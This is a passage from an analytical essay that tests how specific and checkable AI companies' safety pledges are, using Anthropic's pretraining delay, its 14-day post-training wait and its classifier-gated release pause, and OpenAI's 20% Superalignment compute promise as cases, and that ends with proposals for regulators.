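| To which systems | "Our next model" | "Each model that advances the frontier of capabilities" | "New frontier models" |
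| How much | "At least six weeks" | "The first 14 days after training" | No figure |
| By when | "From November to January" | No start or end date for the experiment | "Until we can improve our misuse classifiers" |
| Under what conditions | Longer if Anthropic is "not satisfied" with its progress | Nothing | The classifiers must reach a standard that Amodei does not describe |
| With what evidence | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
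| Who may change it | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| An event that would break it | Full pretraining starts in December | On day five, a researcher uses the new model to design its successor's training | Anthropic releases a new frontier model to everyone with the old classifiers |
| A likely case that divides readers | Anthropic does a large trial run in December | Staff use a nearly finished version before training ends | The classifiers get slightly better |

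The delay in pretraining is the easiest to put a date on. Amodei didn't name the day in November when training would have begun, so a six-week delay could end as early as December 13 or as late as January 11. But "to January" rules out a start in December, which leaves a window of at most eleven days, from January 1 to January 11.

It is harder to know whether Anthropic delayed anything, because outsiders haven't seen its original schedule. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the relevant paragraph on the forum LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One commenter there wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody inside would blow the whistle if the company were using the announcement as a cover for racing ahead. That is some reassurance,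 but a dated copy of the original schedule would be better. METR, SecureBio and Accenture, which CyberScoop lists among the outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic, may be in a position to ask for one.

Outsiders also can't check whether the delay has achieved its purpose. Amodei wrote that the next generation of models would require "a higher standard of alignment and security", and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January, but he didn't describe the standard. Anthropic could therefore start training on January 15 with the work half done and still keep the only part of the pledge that has a number in it.

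The 14-day wait has the most possible readings of the three, although it looks the most exact. It starts "after training", but developers save many intermediate versions of a model, called checkpoints, and can use them before the final one is ready. If staff used a checkpoint for research throughout the final month of training and then stopped for two weeks, Anthropic would have complied with the sentence and still gained most of what the wait was supposed to postpone. Nineteen days before the essay appeared, annawang (2026) pointed out in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* that such a wait could start at the first checkpoint, the final one, or any that is similar enough to the model the company eventually uses.

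"The frontier of capabilities" could mean the best that Anthropic has built or the best that anyone has. On the second reading, a new Claude model that beat every earlier Claude but trailed a competitor's model would not trigger the wait. "Aimed at" is also ambiguous. Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei lists writing code to filter data among the "mundane and unremarkable" ways companies have used AI in the past. If an engineer used the new model on day three to write a filter for the next model's training data, a strict reader would call that research aimed at improving a future model, and a lenient one would call it routine programming.

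Amodei also called the wait "an experiment". *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the wait may grow longer, but an experiment can also end. Amodei gave no minimum number of models that the wait would cover.

When Amodei said the release pause would last "until we can improve our misuse classifiers", he presumably meant until they meet "the standard that we believe more capable models require", which he went on to say they had fallen short of. The literal reading, under which any improvement would let Anthropic resume, is almost certainly wrong. The public will see a general release when it happens, but will not be able to tell whether the classifiers were ready. A release to selected customers might not count as "general".

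Only Anthropic appears to have a say in changing any of this. Amodei described the company's voluntary actions as first steps "which we hope to formalize over time". If they are not yet in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company could drop them without board approval or a published revision, both of which are required to change that policy.

Anthropic could settle most of the doubts in a paragraph by answering three questions. When in November had it planned to start pretraining? Does the 14-day wait cover checkpoints? What result must the classifiers achieve, and on which test?

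### Specific pledges and consequential ones

A reader can complete all seven steps and still not know how much a pledge would achieve. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect of one of Anthropic's measures, a delay in pretraining. The group estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

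Six weeks shrink to a few days because Anthropic has delayed one training run but not its research. Its staff can still use their existing models to find better methods, which will presumably benefit the next run. The 14-day wait is shorter but would apply to each model that advances the frontier, so it could add up to a longer delay. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence (ASI). The table also includes the longer wait that Amodei wants the law to impose on every frontier company.

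| Length of the wait | Delay until AI does all AI research (Lifland) | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

Lifland's figures in the bottom row are for a wait of 60 to 90 days. The two sets of results don't confirm each other, since they come from the same model, and Lifland warns that the uncertainty is high. The estimates for a 14-day wait also assume that the company keeps waiting throughout a period of rapid progress, which is more than Anthropic has promised. Still, Gould and Bostock make a fair comparison with Amodei's September essay, in which he hoped that pacing might gain "an extra year or two", far more than anything in the table.

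Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", and he may also be right. He was comparing it with one American company's lead over another, which he put at no more than a few months. If Anthropic is three months ahead, it has given up about half its lead. The AI Futures Project was looking at when dangerous AI will arrive, which may depend very little on one company's position in a race. Neither comparison takes into account what Anthropic said the time was for. If it uses the six weeks to make its models much harder to steal, the delay will have been useful even if the next model is just as capable by summer.

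Investors don't seem to have minded the delay. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The rise is weak evidence about what the delay cost, because rumours of an encryption breakthrough at Anthropic had spread over the same weekend.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thought the 14-day wait was far too short. In Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he supposed that only six more generations of models separate us from losing control of AI, and that research stops completely during each wait. The total delay would then be 6 × 14 = 84 days. In September he had compared Amodei's plan to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. Once Amodei had given a specific number, Häggström was able to correct the 50 to 85.

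The same essay contains a much larger pledge that fails the test. Amodei wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and added in brackets, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". No other sentence in the essay would change Anthropic's conduct as much. It is easy to imagine an event that would break this pledge, but nearly impossible to observe one, because the condition is a belief, "we" might mean the founders, the board or most of the staff, and the evidence would be in private conversations.

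Some actions matter without being pledges. Constantin reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 people to safety and security work, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. Amodei was describing a move already under way, so the company has little to keep or break, but a hundred experienced researchers could easily have more effect than a late start in January.

### OpenAI's 20% of compute

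In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The team's goal was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI wrote that it was dedicating 20% of "the compute [computing power] we've secured to date" to this effort, and in another sentence it added "over the next four years".

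OpenAI's pledge was more specific than most safety pledges of the time. It included an amount, a purpose and a period, and "to date" fixed the baseline in July 2023. It could still be read in several ways. As an invented example, suppose the chips OpenAI had secured by then could supply 100 units of computing a year, and its total supply doubled every year afterwards.

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
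|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 chips' output, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 20% of one year's output, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 20% of one year's output, mostly at the end | 1 | 1 | 2 | 16 | 20 |
| 20% of everything OpenAI has each year | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 |

The words "to date" exclude the last reading, but many people probably remembered the promise that way. The largest total in the table is 15 times the smallest. "Secured" is also ambiguous, because it could cover chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

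In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it and moved the remaining members to other research groups. Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported that month that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. The sources also said nobody had made clear how to count the 20%. It might have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little at first and most of it in the fourth year.

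If those sources are right, OpenAI broke the promise under the first reading. Under the second, it is unclear whether it did, because a team that gets far less than 20% might still be getting 5%. Under the third, OpenAI was on schedule. A team that didn't know which reading applied could not easily complain that the company was behind.

Disbanding the team alone did not break the pledge, because OpenAI had promised the computing power for work on a problem and could have given it to whoever worked on that problem next. But in the summer of 2024, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed, as it had said the previous July, to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". The new wording dropped the 2023 baseline, which could make the amount far larger. It also replaced research on controlling superintelligence with a category that might include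 filtering ChatGPT's everyday answers. Altman presented the new wording as the old promise, so a reader who had not kept the original text might have missed the change.

The four years run until July 2027. OpenAI does not appear to have published an account of how much computing power the work has received, under either wording. Asking in 2023 how much the team would have used by July 2024 would have exposed the problem.

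### What a regulator can add

An individual reader can do the first five steps alone but usually can't complete the last two, because companies can refuse to show evidence or answer questions. A regulator can require them to do both without deciding how safe AI has to be.

A regulator could require companies to publish each safety pledge as a form with a field for each of the eight parts. A company could enter "none" in any field, including "evidence", but the entry would be public. This requirement could supplement SB 53, which lets companies decide how much detail to give. The regulator could also define terms that most pledges share, such as "deployment" and "the end of training", so that readers could compare two companies' promises without first working out how each company uses those terms.

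Tax authorities in many countries will tell a company in writing how they would treat a transaction it is planning. An AI regulator could reduce ambiguity by doing the same for safety frameworks and publishing its answers. Under such a system, OpenAI or a critic could have asked in 2025 whether OpenAI's misalignment safeguards depended on autonomy.

annawang's proposal for a waiting period shows how much a rule can settle beforehand. The developer files a hash, a short fingerprint of a checkpoint's exact weights, with an auditor. It may then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of days has passed, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90. The rule covers a family of models as soon as one checkpoint is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, and a developer that wrongly claims an exemption pays a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor may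 release one named checkpoint early, and a public body then confirms or revokes the decision. "Substantially" is still vague, but the hash fixes when the clock starts, and the developer doesn't get to declare its own emergency.

Access to records matters most when testing a pledge. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Brittney Ball (2026) highlights Amodei's admission in his September essay that Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". His November proposals would require every frontier company to admit evaluators who can check that its safety practices "operate as described". He also wants the government to be able to block dangerous training and releases, under a process defined well enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports both ideas but doubts that anyone can avoid disputed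 judgments about risk while the science is so immature.

### Where the procedure fails

Two careful readers can follow every step and reach different answers, mostly because the fourth step depends on which readings are "reasonable". They might disagree about the engineer who writes a data filter on day three, for example, even after more discussion. Even the researchers who scored the White House commitments disagreed about many cases at first. It helps if two people do the test separately before they compare notes. They can then ask the company about any sentence on which they differ.

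The test also favors precise pledges, and precise rules encourage people to meet the wording rather than the purpose. A student who has to write at least 500 words may pad a good 450-word essay. Similarly, a company that has to wait 14 days "after training" has a reason to do more with its checkpoints before training ends. Tightening a rule to prevent this kind of behavior can create other problems. For example, annawang considered a stricter rule that would also stop the developer from training the next checkpoint during the wait, but rejected it partly because developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing.

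Companies can limit this by publishing a rule's purpose beside the rule. Amodei did so when he called the 14-day wait a step towards preventing AI from building its successors without human involvement. If Anthropic kept to the 14 days but did the same research with a checkpoint from a week earlier, it would not have broken the pledge as worded, but a critic could use Amodei's explanation to show that the wait had not served its purpose.
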